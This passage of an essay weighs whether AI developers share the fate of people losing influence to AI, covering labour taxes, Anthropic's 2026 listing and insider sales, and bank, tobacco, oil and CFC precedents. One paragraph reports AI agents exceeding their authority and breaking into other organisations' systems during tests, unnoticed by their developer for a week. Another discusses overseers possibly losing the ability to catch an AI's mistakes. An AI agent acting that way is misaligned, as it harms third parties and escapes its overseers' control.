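Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how much taxed work people give up as the tax rises. If ε is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, the maximum is about 46% of national income when labour receives 60% of that income, about 42% when labour receives 53%, and 18% when labour receives 20%. The American labour share covers businesses outside farming, so it is only a rough measure for the whole economy.

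To collect the full 42%, a government would have to take about four-fifths of everybody's pay, which few electorates would accept. Governments are far from running out of wages to tax, so they still have strong reasons to keep people healthy, trained and employed. The incentive that Kulveit and colleagues worry about would start to fail only after labour's share had fallen much further than it has so far.

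Countries that live on something other than their citizens' work are the closest test of what happens next. Irwin and colleagues point to Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments earn most of their income from oil and so have less reason to look after people. They make the comparison only briefly, in a paper about tax, but political scientists have studied the pattern in detail. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found a strong association between oil exports and authoritarian rule, both inside and outside the Middle East. One of his explanations is that governments with oil money tax less, and people who pay little tax demand less say in government.

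Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disagreed in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They compared each country with its own past over much longer periods and found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on oil or minerals. They argued that comparisons between countries mix up the effect of oil with whatever else made some countries authoritarian. If they are right, the retired teacher can take some comfort, because a democracy that stopped needing his taxes might keep its institutions anyway. But neither study covers a government that could do without its citizens' work as well as their taxes.

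AI money is also harder to tax than oil money, because an AI company can at least move its profits abroad, while an oilfield has to stay where it is. Irwin and colleagues describe how multinational companies transfer their digital assets to affiliates in low-tax countries, and note that nearly all the leading AI developers are based in a handful of rich countries. If a Portuguese insurer replaces its claims handlers with an American company's system, Portugal loses the tax on their wages and may collect little from the supplier. A Portuguese teacher's pension could then come under pressure while an American teacher's is rising, so the order in which people lose influence may depend as much on their country as on their job.

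As a remedy, they propose a surcharge on AI use, which governments would collect in the country where people use it. That would send some of the money back to Portugal. However, they would charge only final consumers, not businesses, so the tax would miss the insurer.

The $100 million lobbying effort described earlier shows that AI companies are trying to shape politics, but it is also evidence that elected politicians still matter, because companies would not pay to lobby people who had no power. A widening gap between what voters want from AI policy and what they get would be a better sign of lost influence. That gap would still have to be compared with those in other industries, since tobacco companies held off regulation for decades without AI.

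### Firms that depend on a competitor

The turning point for the software owner in the earlier scenario was a contract that let another company cut her off. Cursor, which makes an AI tool for programmers, faced something similar in August 2026. After SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI gave notice that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed 12 November as the date. SpaceX develops AI models that compete with OpenAI's.

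The notice is good evidence about influence but weak evidence about income. A firm with a popular product and plenty of money can still find that a supplier decides what the product can do. Cursor had alternatives, since its new owner has models and other companies sell theirs. An accounting software firm without a rich parent company would find it harder to switch, particularly if it had spent years building its product around one company's model.

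Three companies dominate business use of AI, but customers are much better off with three competing suppliers than with one, and the companies' ranking changes. In August 2026, press reports put Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion and OpenAI's above $40 billion. By late September, Axios was reporting nearly $70 billion for OpenAI. These figures came largely from unnamed sources and may not be exactly comparable, but they suggest that a founder who leads the industry one month may not lead it the next.

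Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give dependent firms another way out. On an index run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, the strongest model scored 58 in September 2026. Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its best open-weight model. That is a real gap, but software that handles insurance claims may not need the strongest model. If open-weight models stay close behind, a developer that raised its prices sharply would lose customers to them. The companies that release these models could stop, however, and dependent firms would then be stuck with the last version they had downloaded.

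The same models don't help the claims handler, and they make her cheaper to replace. Competition between developers can protect the software owner's influence while weakening the claims handler's, which is one reason to expect workers to lose influence before rival firms do.

### AI companies and their own systems

Anthropic has published the most direct measure of how much work AI has taken over inside a developer. In September 2026 it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Humans still supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figure depends partly on Claude's judgement of its own contribution.

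In the earlier scenario, the founder's rivals let AI systems choose research projects only after fifteen good years, long after the claims handler had lost her job. If Anthropic's figure is roughly right, AI began to take a leading part in research within four years of ChatGPT's release, while economists were still arguing about whether it had taken any jobs from young people. The losses may therefore come much closer together than the late-cost argument assumes.

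But delegating work does not by itself mean losing influence, so it would be more useful to know how often Anthropic's staff overrule Claude and how often they turn out to be right. Suppose they overruled it in one case in five in February and one in fifty in August. Claude might have improved, or the staff might have lost the ability to spot its mistakes, and the 26% would be the same in both cases.

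OpenAI described a more modest handover in the same month. It said it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set its research priorities. According to Help Net Security, a person had to step in during more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Engineers who step in that often have not lost control, though they may be doing less of the work they trained for.

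Several developers also disclosed in 2026 that their agents had exceeded their authority, in some cases by getting into other organisations' computer systems during tests. After one such attack in July, OpenAI took about a week to find that its own agents were probably responsible, and by then the organisation they had attacked had already made the break-in public. The companies could still stop their agents, and some paused work for a time, so these were temporary failures of control, and the people in charge kept their authority. But the shared-fate argument depends on developers noticing early when they are losing control, and in this case the organisation that was attacked noticed before OpenAI did.

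Governments can reduce a developer's control even if its AI works perfectly. In September 2026, Reuters reported that an official at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, had confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. An inquiry can be expensive and embarrassing, but it does not determine what a company builds. If this one led to an order dictating what the companies build, they would lose some influence because elected governments still had theirs.

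The evidence fits the assumed order only in part. Young workers have probably lost some influence, though perhaps not mainly to AI, and there is no good measure of any loss among citizens. Cursor's case shows that a firm can lose access to a model while its industry is booming. Developers are already handing over decisions, but unlike the other groups, they are being paid more as they do it. An engineer who lets Claude run her experiments finishes more of them and sees her shares go up, so she may not notice a loss as quickly as a graduate who can't find work as an analyst.

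## Whether insiders can sell or leave before they are affected

An engineer whose shares keep rising can sell some of them. If she expects AI to harm people like her in the end, she could take the money, resign and buy a house somewhere remote. The shared-fate argument gets weaker as more insiders are able to escape like this. (Insiders are the founders, executives, staff and early investors who hold a company's shares and know more about it than the public.)

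Selling shares, resigning and arranging a refuge protect an insider from different things. If she sells, she no longer loses money when the company does badly. If she resigns, she stops taking part in the company's work but gives up her say in what it builds. A refuge or a second passport might keep her family safe from violence or a hostile government, whatever happens to her shares.

### What Anthropic's founders sold

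Anthropic's seven founders sold some of their shares when the company listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026. The company offered 980 million shares at $83 each, a price set the day before, and 23,648,646 of them came from existing holders (Anthropic, 2026). That was 3,378,378 shares from each founder, or about $280 million apiece. When the offering closed, Anthropic (2026) reported that the banks running the sale had bought another 147 million shares, bringing the total to 1.127 billion. The company sold those extra shares, not the founders.

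Each founder sold about 1.4% of their holding and kept shares worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. These estimates are based on the 241 to 245 million shares each founder held at the end of September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, which took the figures from the prospectus. The share counts include some stock options and, for Dario Amodei, shares that he only votes on behalf of others.

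They also say they intend to give 80% of their equity to charity, though 凤凰网's *Anthropic七位创始人IPO套现近20亿美元* (2026) notes that the pledge is voluntary and revocable. A founder who honoured it would keep about $4 billion. The $280 million is 7% of that, so he would have secured a slightly larger share of his personal fortune than 1.4%.

The rest is covered by a lock-up, an agreement that bars insiders from selling for a set time after a company lists. The founders' lock-up ends shortly after Anthropic publishes its results for the third quarter of 2027, or after 365 days if that comes sooner. But Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* explains that they may transfer up to 29% of the shares it covers after the first-quarter results or on the 180th day. That day falls in mid-May 2027, by which time a founder could have disposed of about 30% of the shares he held before the listing.

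Anthropic's founders can sell shares without losing their control. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing that opened the listing process, gives a company owned by the founders one special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and no claim on profits. Astera's *Сооснователи Anthropic планируют продать часть акций при выходе на биржу* puts the founders' total share of the votes at 51.1%. The 50.1% does not shrink when founders sell ordinary shares, so they could turn much of their wealth into cash and still help run the company.

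Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026) presents the sale as a privilege. The founders had a fixed price before the public could trade, while anyone who bought at the first trade, at $111.50, had lost 27% by the close on 24 November. That is partly fair, but each founder would have received $96 million more at that first trade. The shares each founder still held also lost about $3.6 billion in value as the price fell from $97.17 at the end of the first day to $81.91 on 24 November, a loss 13 times what each had been paid in the sale.

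### What staff could sell

Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, gives the most widely reported figure, a combined $232 billion for about 5,300 employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) shows where it comes from. The final prospectus lists options on 1.77 billion shares and 1.03 billion restricted stock units, which are promises of shares. At $83 a share, these total $232.5 billion.

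Staff do not have that money. Option holders must first pay an average of $2.91 a share to exercise their options, about $5 billion in all, and most people will owe tax. Some of the awards belong to people who have already left, and others have not vested, so their holders would lose them by leaving now. The total omits ordinary shares that staff already own.

The average of $43.9 million per person also doesn't describe anyone in particular. Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, estimates that about 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million each, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*. Sacra, a research firm, also estimates about 2,800 people, but it counts those with at least $1 million in vested equity and includes former staff. Both estimates come from models, and Reuters could not verify either, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of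 millionaires*.

Staff had one large chance to sell before the listing. In April 2026, Anthropic completed a tender offer in which selected shareholders, including current and former employees, sold 179.9 million shares at a set price of $25.91, for about $4.66 billion (IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*). The April price was less than a third of November's offer price, so an engineer who sold because she was worried about the company's future gave up more than two-thirds of what her shares would have been worth in November.

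Staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, and they can sell another 35% after the company publishes its 2026 results. Financial Express puts the first-day maximum at 316 million shares, which implies that staff, directors and consultants held about 3.2 billion. Nobody has published how many they sold. The staff figures in the table are upper limits, calculated as if this group supplied all the shares in the April offer and everybody sold as soon as the rules allowed.

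| Date | Share of holding a founder could have shed | Share of holdings staff could have shed |
|---|---|---|
| After the April 2026 offer | None reported | 5% |
| First day of trading | 1.4% | 15% |
| After the 2026 results | 1.4% | 48% |
| Mid-May 2027 | 30% | More, in stages |
| November 2027 | All of it | All that has vested |

After the two early windows, most staff can sell only through a plan that they write in advance, setting the number of shares, the price and the date. American regulators require a wait of at least 30 days between making such a plan and selling, and Anthropic is extending it to 60 for many employees (Mint). The rule is meant to prevent insider trading, and it should stop someone from selling the day after learning that a new model has failed, but an engineer who expects human influence to be gone by 2045 could still sell long before then.

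Some staff may borrow against their shares to get cash without selling, though they still owe the bank if the price collapses. Others will give shares away. Anthropic matches donations three to one for people it hired before 17 May 2024, on up to half of their vested shares. Giving shares away makes a person less exposed to the company's failure but no better protected against anything else.

### Insiders at other companies

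OpenAI's insiders have no public market for their shares. The company had planned to list in 2026 but then delayed, and Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports Altman's explanation that it wanted to deal with safety concerns first. If that was the reason, people with a lot of money at stake have put off a payday for safety, as the shared-fate argument predicts. But 2026 was also a poor year to list. Gulf News quotes an analyst who said that eight of the year's ten largest American listings were trading below their offer price the day before Anthropic's debut.

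OpenAI's staff have been able to sell shares privately. In October 2025, according to press reports, current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of stock to outside investors at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. They depended on the company to arrange the sale, so it could decide who sold, when and how much.

SpaceX, which took over Elon Musk's AI company xAI early in 2026, listed in June and raised $85.7 billion in total. About 4,400 of its 22,000 staff became millionaires, many after more than a decade there. Holders of xAI shares reduced their exposure to AI without selling anything, because they now own part of a rocket and satellite business. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so most of its 5,300 had worked there for less than two years when they could first sell shares on the stock exchange. Nobody in this debate expects gradual disempowerment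 to reach developers that fast.

Insiders at Google and Meta have been able to trade their shares for many years. Mark Zuckerberg has regularly sold Meta shares and still controls about 60% of the votes with about 13% of the shares, while Larry Page and Sergey Brin have just over half the votes at Google's parent company, Alphabet. Anthropic's special share is a new form of this arrangement. Companies can also spread their risks. Google develops its own models but was also an early investor in Anthropic and has made large gains from its listing (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO*), so Google's shareholders profit whichever company wins.

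### What a seller can escape

Selling before a loss helps only if the buyer does not expect the loss. Suppose a company pays its shareholders $2 a share this year and raises the payment by 3% a year for ever. To an investor who discounts the future at 5%, the share is worth $100. If there is a probability p that the payments will stop in year T, the share is worth less:

Value = 100 × (1 − p × e^(−0.02T))

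Say a founder puts the chance that they will stop in year 30 at 50%. The share is then worth about $73 to him. If buyers put the chance at 20%, they will pay $89, and he gains $16 by selling. If they agree with him, they pay $73 and he gains nothing. If they are gloomier than he is and put it at 70%, they offer $62 and he should keep his shares. (The numbers are invented.)

The founder therefore needs an advantage over buyers, and it is not obvious that he has one. He knows more than they do about next year's model, which helps him sell before a loss in year 2, but he may know no more than a well-read pension fund manager about whether property law will protect shareholders in 2056.

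Anthropic also warned buyers about some of the dangers. Its filing has about 94 pages on risks, including an AI catastrophe so costly that the company could not insure against it (IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*). Investors still asked for several times as many shares as were available, and the final price was above the company's suggested range of $70 to $78. They may have judged the risks small or treated the warnings as legal boilerplate. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the filing understates the danger, mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating most alignment problems as ordinary ones (Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). If he is right, the warnings were too mild for the price to reflect what the founders believe.

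Large sales by insiders also make buyers wonder what the sellers know. Anthropic's shares fell by as much as 10% before trading opened on 20 November. Gulf News attributed the fall to fear of insider selling, although technology shares were falling across Asia and the United States that morning. Only about 6% of the company's shares were publicly held. The founders still hold about one and a half times as many shares as were sold in the whole public offering, so they could not sell them all quickly at close to $83.

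If a founder sells at a good price and buys government bonds, houses and a fund that holds every large company, he no longer depends on Anthropic, but he still depends on the state to recognise what he owns. Some of the writers discussed earlier expect ownership to stop giving people influence over an AI economy, and others deny this. If it does stop, bondholders will presumably lose influence as well as shareholders.

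Selling could even leave an engineer less protected. During gradual disempowerment, AI shares are the asset most likely to gain while others lose, so an engineer who swaps them for a broad fund is buying into the businesses that her own company is trying to replace. In February 2026, Anthropic's announcement of a new automation tool caused a $285 billion fall in the shares of software, financial and asset management companies, according to Caproasia. Market falls are hard to attribute to one announcement, but an engineer who had sold her Anthropic shares to buy software companies would have lost money that week.

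### Harm that does not lower the price

When an insurer replaces its claims handlers with AI, the handlers bear the loss, not the AI company's shareholders. Suppose the handlers together earned $10 million a year and the AI service costs $1 million. The handlers lose $10 million, the insurer saves $9 million, and the AI company's revenue rises by $1 million. Someone buying the AI company's shares will pay for the extra revenue and has no reason to deduct the lost wages.

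So even if every buyer foresees the harm exactly, the share price need not fall and may well rise. Anthropic's prospectus in effect puts its potential market at $40 trillion. That figure comes from the value of the work that knowledge workers worldwide did in 2025, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*. Not all of that would be lost wages, since some customers will use Claude to do more work with the same staff. But an investor who became convinced that AI would replace claims handlers everywhere would have a reason to pay more than $83.

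The harm could reach shareholders later. Households without wages buy less insurance, and insurers with fewer customers need less AI. Angry voters might also tax the company or break it up while their votes still counted. Buyers who thought these outcomes likely would pay less for the shares, so a founder who sold would bear some of the workers' loss. A gradual loss of political influence makes this less likely over time, because voters would be less and less able to impose the tax.

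| What happens | Effect on the developer's shares | What an early sale achieves |
|---|---|---|
| A rival overtakes the company | They fall | Avoids the loss, if buyers did not expect it |
| The company's AI causes a disaster it cannot insure | They fall, perhaps to nothing | Avoids the loss of money, if the seller survives |
| Workers and voters lose influence | Little change, or a rise | Gives up a gain |
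| Ownership stops giving people influence | All shares matter less | Very little |

Insiders can at least partly escape the first two cases by selling. Their interests are closest to everyone else's in these cases, because a company that fears an accident will try to prevent one. In the third case, insiders have nothing to escape.

### Leaving

People who resign from an AI company usually keep their vested equity and lose the rest. At the end of September 2026, holders of Anthropic options had paper gains of about $119 billion. If they had all resigned that day, they would have kept the roughly $73 billion that had vested and given up about $46 billion. The unvested gains are a strong reason to stay for another year or two, but that reason weakens as the remaining options vest.

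Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, is the best-known departing employee to put his equity at risk. He resigned from OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly, and he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. He believed that refusing would cost him vested equity worth about 85% of his family's wealth. After Vox reported the terms, OpenAI dropped them and promised not to take back anybody's vested shares, so he did not lose the money.

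Most of the prominent people who have left AI developers have stayed in the industry. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and built one of its main competitors. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling future systems, resigned the same year, complained publicly that safety had come second to products, and joined Anthropic. After OpenAI dismissed him, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote a long essay predicting superintelligence within a few years, then started an investment fund to profit from the AI boom. They disagreed about who should build AI or how, or saw a chance to make money, and none of them seems to have been trying to escape its effects.

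A founder who resigned because he feared that gradual disempowerment would leave him powerless in year 18 would keep his money but lose much of his influence on the day he left. At Anthropic, each founder who stays has one vote on how to use the special share. If fewer than three founders remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the company takes the share back without paying for it.

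The listing might make resignation more common among staff. An engineer with $10 million in the bank can refuse an order without worrying about her mortgage, and she can talk to a journalist if she is willing to risk a lawsuit. Earlier she seemed the best audience for the shared-fate argument, since AI could take her job early, and money makes it easier for her to act on that argument. But money also makes losing the job less frightening, so she may retire, and the company would replace her.

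### Refuges and second passports

Some people who build or pay for AI have prepared places to go in a disaster. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and an early backer of OpenAI, guessed that more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires had bought some kind of insurance against the apocalypse, according to Evan Osnos's 2017 New Yorker article *Doomsday Prep for the Super-Rich*. Altman told the magazine in 2016 that he kept guns, gold, antibiotics, water and gas masks, and had land in Big Sur he could fly to. Wired reported in 2023 that Zuckerberg's estate in Hawaii would include an underground shelter of about 5,000 square feet. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) describes Sutskever telling colleagues at OpenAI that they would build a bunker before they released AGI.

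These preparations show that rich technologists think about catastrophe, but they are poor evidence that anyone expects to escape one caused by AI, because most of the reported fears were of pandemics, war or unrest. Altman said at a Wall Street Journal event in 2023 that none of this preparation would help if AGI went wrong, which matches Barnett's view of a sudden catastrophe.

A bunker is even less useful against a slow loss of influence, because there is no clear day to enter it. If the founder in the earlier scenario had shut himself away in year 10 to be safe, he would have lost control eight years early. A shelter could, however, protect him from the anger of people who had lost their jobs, which may come long before he loses anything himself.

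A second citizenship is more useful, because countries may not all change at the same speed. The investor Peter Thiel became a citizen of New Zealand in 2011 after spending only 12 days there. If the American government stopped protecting its residents' property, he could live under one that still did. But that protection depends on a state that needs its citizens, and a small country that buys its AI from a few foreign companies may have little power left to protect anyone. The independence that makes a country a good refuge also keeps a rich newcomer from controlling it. In 2022, the local council refused Thiel permission to build a lodge near Lake Wānaka.

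Money is the protection best suited to a gradual loss of influence. A founder can pay for human doctors and teachers after most people can no longer afford them, and for lawyers who know which officials still make decisions. He could live very well like that for decades. He would still have no say in how the AI economy develops, but he may not mind, and neither would his children if they had never had one.

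### The company's fate and everyone else's

The founders' remaining shares are the best evidence that they have not tried to get out. Investors were so keen to buy that the founders could have asked to sell far more than 1.4%. They also accepted a longer lock-up than their staff. Each still has around $20 billion in Anthropic, and would lose nearly all of it if the company caused a disaster. On the day of the listing, Amodei wrote, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," and promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that the company's systems were safe (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's 5,300 employees are worth over $50 million each after blockbuster IPO*).

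That exposure gives the founders good reasons to prevent accidents, break-ins and anything else that would bring the company down, but it also makes caution expensive. If a pause of several months took 10% off the share price, each founder would lose about $2 billion, seven times what he or she took out at the listing. A founder who had sold everything would lose nothing by pausing. Keeping their shares has tied the founders more closely to Anthropic's success, and if people lose influence slowly, that success could continue for years while the claims handler and the teacher lose theirs.

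On Mowshowitz's reading, the filing supports the same conclusion. He thinks the core of the business plan is AI that improves AI, and he says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals without this. He also concludes that Anthropic would voluntarily admit outside evaluators but would not act alone to slow the whole frontier. This is in tension with Amodei's promise, though the two are compatible if he expects the company's systems to be safe at the speed the industry sets.

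Anthropic has one body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members by design have no financial interest in the company. The trust elects and removes most of the board, so in principle its trustees could support a pause that cost every founder $2 billion. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and he notes that the founders and employees, nearly all of whom own shares, can together overrule it.

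## Whether distant personal costs have restrained people who profit now

Anthropic's founders have kept most of their wealth in the company, which should make them careful with the company. Before 2008, the heads of America's big banks also owned large stakes in their own banks. They lost much of that money in the crash, and economists still disagree about whether those stakes restrained them.

Banking should be an easy case for the shared-fate argument, because the harm arrived within a few years and directly lowered share prices. Cigarettes, oil and ozone-depleting chemicals are closer to gradual disempowerment, because their harm built up slowly and fell mostly on people outside the companies.

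### Bankers before 2008

Bear Stearns, a Wall Street investment bank, sold itself to JPMorgan in an emergency deal in March 2008, and Lehman Brothers went bankrupt six months later. Bear Stearns's chairman, who had been chief executive until that January, got $61 million for shares worth $963 million at their peak in early 2007. Lehman's chief executive lost $931 million, also measured from the peak value of his shares. Many commentators concluded that the two men had failed to see the risk, reasoning that nobody would knowingly bring such losses on himself.

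Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, showed that these losses came at the end of a very profitable period. They used regulatory filings to add up what the top five executives at each bank received from cash bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008, then subtracted the value of the shares and options the executives already held at the start.

| Top five executives, in millions of 2009 dollars | Bear Stearns | Lehman |
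|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses | 327 | 164 |
| Net proceeds from selling shares | 1,106 | 850 |
| Value of shares left after the collapse | 29 | 0 |
| Holdings at the start of 2000 | −798 | −601 |
| Net gain | 664 | 413 |

Neither bank made its executives repay a bonus when the profits behind it disappeared. Both banks made executives wait five years before selling most share awards. But these executives had worked there for a long time, so they could sell some of their older awards every year, and each team sold more shares before the collapse than it still held at the time. Anthropic's lock-up may work the same way, since it will restrain a founder much more in 2027 than in 2032.

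But the gains were uneven. Bear Stearns's chairman ended the nine years only about $28 million ahead, a poor return on initial holdings of $360 million. The executives would also have been far richer if their banks had survived. Bebchuk and colleagues accept that the executives did not expect a collapse, or they would have sold everything they could. They claim only that executives who can take money out after a few good years have a reason to accept too much risk of a later disaster, whether or not it influenced these particular executives.

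In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010) reached nearly the opposite conclusion from a much larger sample, the chief executives of 95 American banks and financial firms. At the end of 2006, the typical executive held shares and options worth more than eight times his pay for that year. The executives could have sold if they had seen the crash coming, but more than three-quarters reported no sales during the next two years. Fahlenbrach and Stulz also looked for trades that would have protected the executives against a fall in the share price and found none. The average loss on shares was $31.5 million, but a few very large holdings pulled up that figure, and the median loss was $5.1 million.

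Fahlenbrach and Stulz also found that a bigger stake did not make a chief executive more careful. Banks whose chief executives stood to gain or lose more from the share price did worse in the crisis, with returns about 9.6 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in that stake. Their explanation is that these chief executives took risks they thought shareholders would welcome, and the risks turned out badly. This gives some reason to doubt that the stakes Anthropic's founders still hold will make them careful.

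Both findings can be right because the two studies start counting at different times. Fahlenbrach and Stulz start at the end of 2006, when the banks' share prices were close to their peak and executives at Bear Stearns and Lehman had already been taking out money for seven years. *Bank Executive Compensation And Capital Requirements Reform* (Bhagat and Bolton, 2011) tries several starting dates for the chief executives of 14 of the largest American financial institutions. As a group, they lost about $2.0 billion on their shares in 2008. When their pay and share sales are counted from 2000, they still came out $649 million ahead. Counted from 2002, they were about $52 million ahead, and from 2004, $412 million behind.

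Whether Lehman's chief executive gained or lost money depends on the method of calculation. He gained about $222 million by the first study's figures and lost $311 million by Bhagat and Bolton's. The first calculation subtracts what his holdings were worth in 2000, while the second subtracts what he lost in 2008 on shares that had risen a great deal in between. Filings cannot show whether the gain since 2000 or the loss in 2008 matters more to someone deciding whether to take a risk, because that is a question about psychology.

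Bhagat and Bolton argue that pay encouraged the risk-taking. Their best evidence is that between 2000 and 2008, the typical chief executive at the 14 giant banks made net sales of shares equal to about 60% of his initial holding, compared with 4% at smaller banks that took no government rescue money. They also explain how a chief executive could profit from a project he knows to be bad. Suppose that each year a trading strategy has five chances in six of earning $500 million and one chance in six of losing $5 billion. On average it loses about $417 million a year. If investors think the worst case is a loss of only $1 billion, they will value it at an average gain of $250 million a year and bid up the shares, and the chief executive can sell while they do. There is a 40% chance that the strategy makes money in each of its first five years.

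*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) tests whether people inside the banks knew something about housing that investors didn't. It examines what traders and managers who attended the mortgage-securities industry's main conference in 2006 had done with their own homes. Anyone who knew that house prices were about to collapse should have sold, or at least avoided buying more. Instead, members of the group bought second homes and moved to more expensive ones between 2004 and 2006. Their property did worse than that of lawyers outside real estate and stock analysts who did not cover housebuilders. The method cannot detect someone who bet against housing in some other way, but it suggests that most of these people believed in what they were selling.

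Barnett could cite the house-buying traders in support of his view that ignorance is a bigger danger than selfishness. But the same evidence weakens the reassurance that he and others draw from developers' own stake, because the traders had about as strong a personal reason to foresee the crash as anyone, and they missed it. Heads of AI companies differ in that several of them have publicly described the danger and gone ahead anyway.

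Bhagat and Bolton propose paying senior bankers only in shares and options that they could not cash in until two to four years after leaving. This might have changed decisions at Lehman, but it would do little about gradual disempowerment. A founder who retired in year 10 of the earlier scenario could sell everything by year 14, while his shares were still rising.

### Cigarettes and oil

Lung cancer usually appears decades after a person starts smoking, so cigarette makers earned money long before their customers fell ill. In *The Cigarette Papers* (1996), Stanton Glantz and colleagues examined several thousand pages of internal documents from the American cigarette company Brown & Williamson and its British parent. In 1963 Brown & Williamson's chief lawyer wrote that the company was in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug. In 1994 the heads of the seven largest American tobacco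 companies, including Brown & Williamson, told Congress they did not believe that nicotine was addictive. According to the New York Times, they also said they would rather their own children did not smoke.

Some of the people who profited from cigarettes suffered the harm themselves or saw it in their families. R. J. Reynolds Jr., whose father founded the company behind Camel cigarettes, died of emphysema in 1964. His son Patrick later sold his shares and campaigned against smoking. What Patrick had seen restrained him, but only after he gave up whatever small influence he had over the company, which went on selling cigarettes.

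Legal costs had more effect than family illness, though some of that effect was perverse. Glantz and colleagues describe lawyers steering research away from evidence that smokers could use in court. The main companies settled with 46 states only in 1998, more than forty years after scientists learned of the link with lung cancer. They agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and to accept limits on advertising. Fear of lawsuits could similarly discourage an AI company from studying how many claims handlers its product displaced, because the results might be useful mainly to its critics.

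In 1969, cigarette companies told Congress that they would all stop advertising on television and radio if the law protected their agreement from antitrust claims. A ban suited them because each company advertised largely to keep up with the others, so stopping together saved them all money. It also ended the free airtime that broadcasters had been giving to anti-smoking messages. People continued to smoke after the ban.

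The tobacco comparison is weakest on who is harmed. A doctor can eventually diagnose a smoker's illness and testify to its cause, but the retired teacher could never prove which company made his vote matter less. Tobacco also harms its customers, whereas AI's customers (insurers, for example) may be happy with the product. Climate change is a closer comparison in this respect, because burning fuel harms people who never bought any.

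Exxon's scientists understood the climate problem early. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared the company's forecasts from 1977 to 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Between 63% and 83% of the forecasts were accurate, and on average they predicted about 0.2°C of warming per decade. An earlier study by Supran and Oreskes found that about 80% of the company's internal documents on the subject acknowledged that climate change was real and caused by humans. Only 12% of its newspaper advertorials did, while 81% expressed doubt. ExxonMobil denies misleading the public and says that its critics chose documents selectively. Its defenders can also point out that its scientists published much of their work, and that governments had similar forecasts and did little in response.

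Oil companies sometimes acted on climate forecasts when their own property was at risk. In 1989 the New York Times reported that Shell was designing a North Sea gas platform to stand a metre or two higher than usual, to allow for rising seas. Raising a platform costs little and Shell would keep all of the benefit, whereas cutting oil production would have cost it a lot and mostly benefited other people. If self-interest is all that restrains AI developers, we should likewise expect them to protect their own offices, models and share price first.

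An oil executive who was 55 in 1980 had little reason to expect that warming would hurt him, so his choices are better evidence than a banker's of how people respond to distant harm. But warming never threatened to replace him, as AI might replace a founder, and a founder who values his influence might work harder to protect it than oil executives worked to protect the climate.

### Why DuPont stopped making CFCs

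In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. The main harm would be extra cases of skin cancer over many decades. DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health. But it disputed the evidence, and in the early 1980s, when new regulation looked unlikely, it stopped most of its research into substitutes.

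British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. The following year DuPont supported international limits, and in September 1987 governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which required production cuts. Even then, DuPont's chief executive turned down a request from three American senators to honour the old promise. Three weeks later, in March 1988, after a large scientific review found ozone losses well beyond Antarctica, the company announced that it would phase out CFCs.

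DuPont gave the new science as its reason. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argue in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that the company also had a commercial one. CFCs were cheap, not very profitable, and only about 2% of its sales. A worldwide ban would create a market for more expensive replacements, which DuPont was well placed to supply. The ban would also bind competitors, so DuPont would not lose customers to a company still selling CFCs.

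There is little sign that fear of personal harm influenced DuPont's executives. They ran the same small extra risk of skin cancer as everyone else in 1975, when they fought regulation of CFCs, and in 1988, when they accepted it. By 1988 the evidence and the law had changed, and the company had the prospect of selling substitutes.

AI companies have no harmless substitute to sell, as refrigerant makers did. An AI system is worth less to an insurer if it leaves the claims handlers in their jobs. Nobody has measured a loss of human influence the way scientists measured the ozone hole. The use of a rule that covers all producers might carry over to AI, and several AI companies began asking for such a rule in 2026.

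### AI companies in 2026

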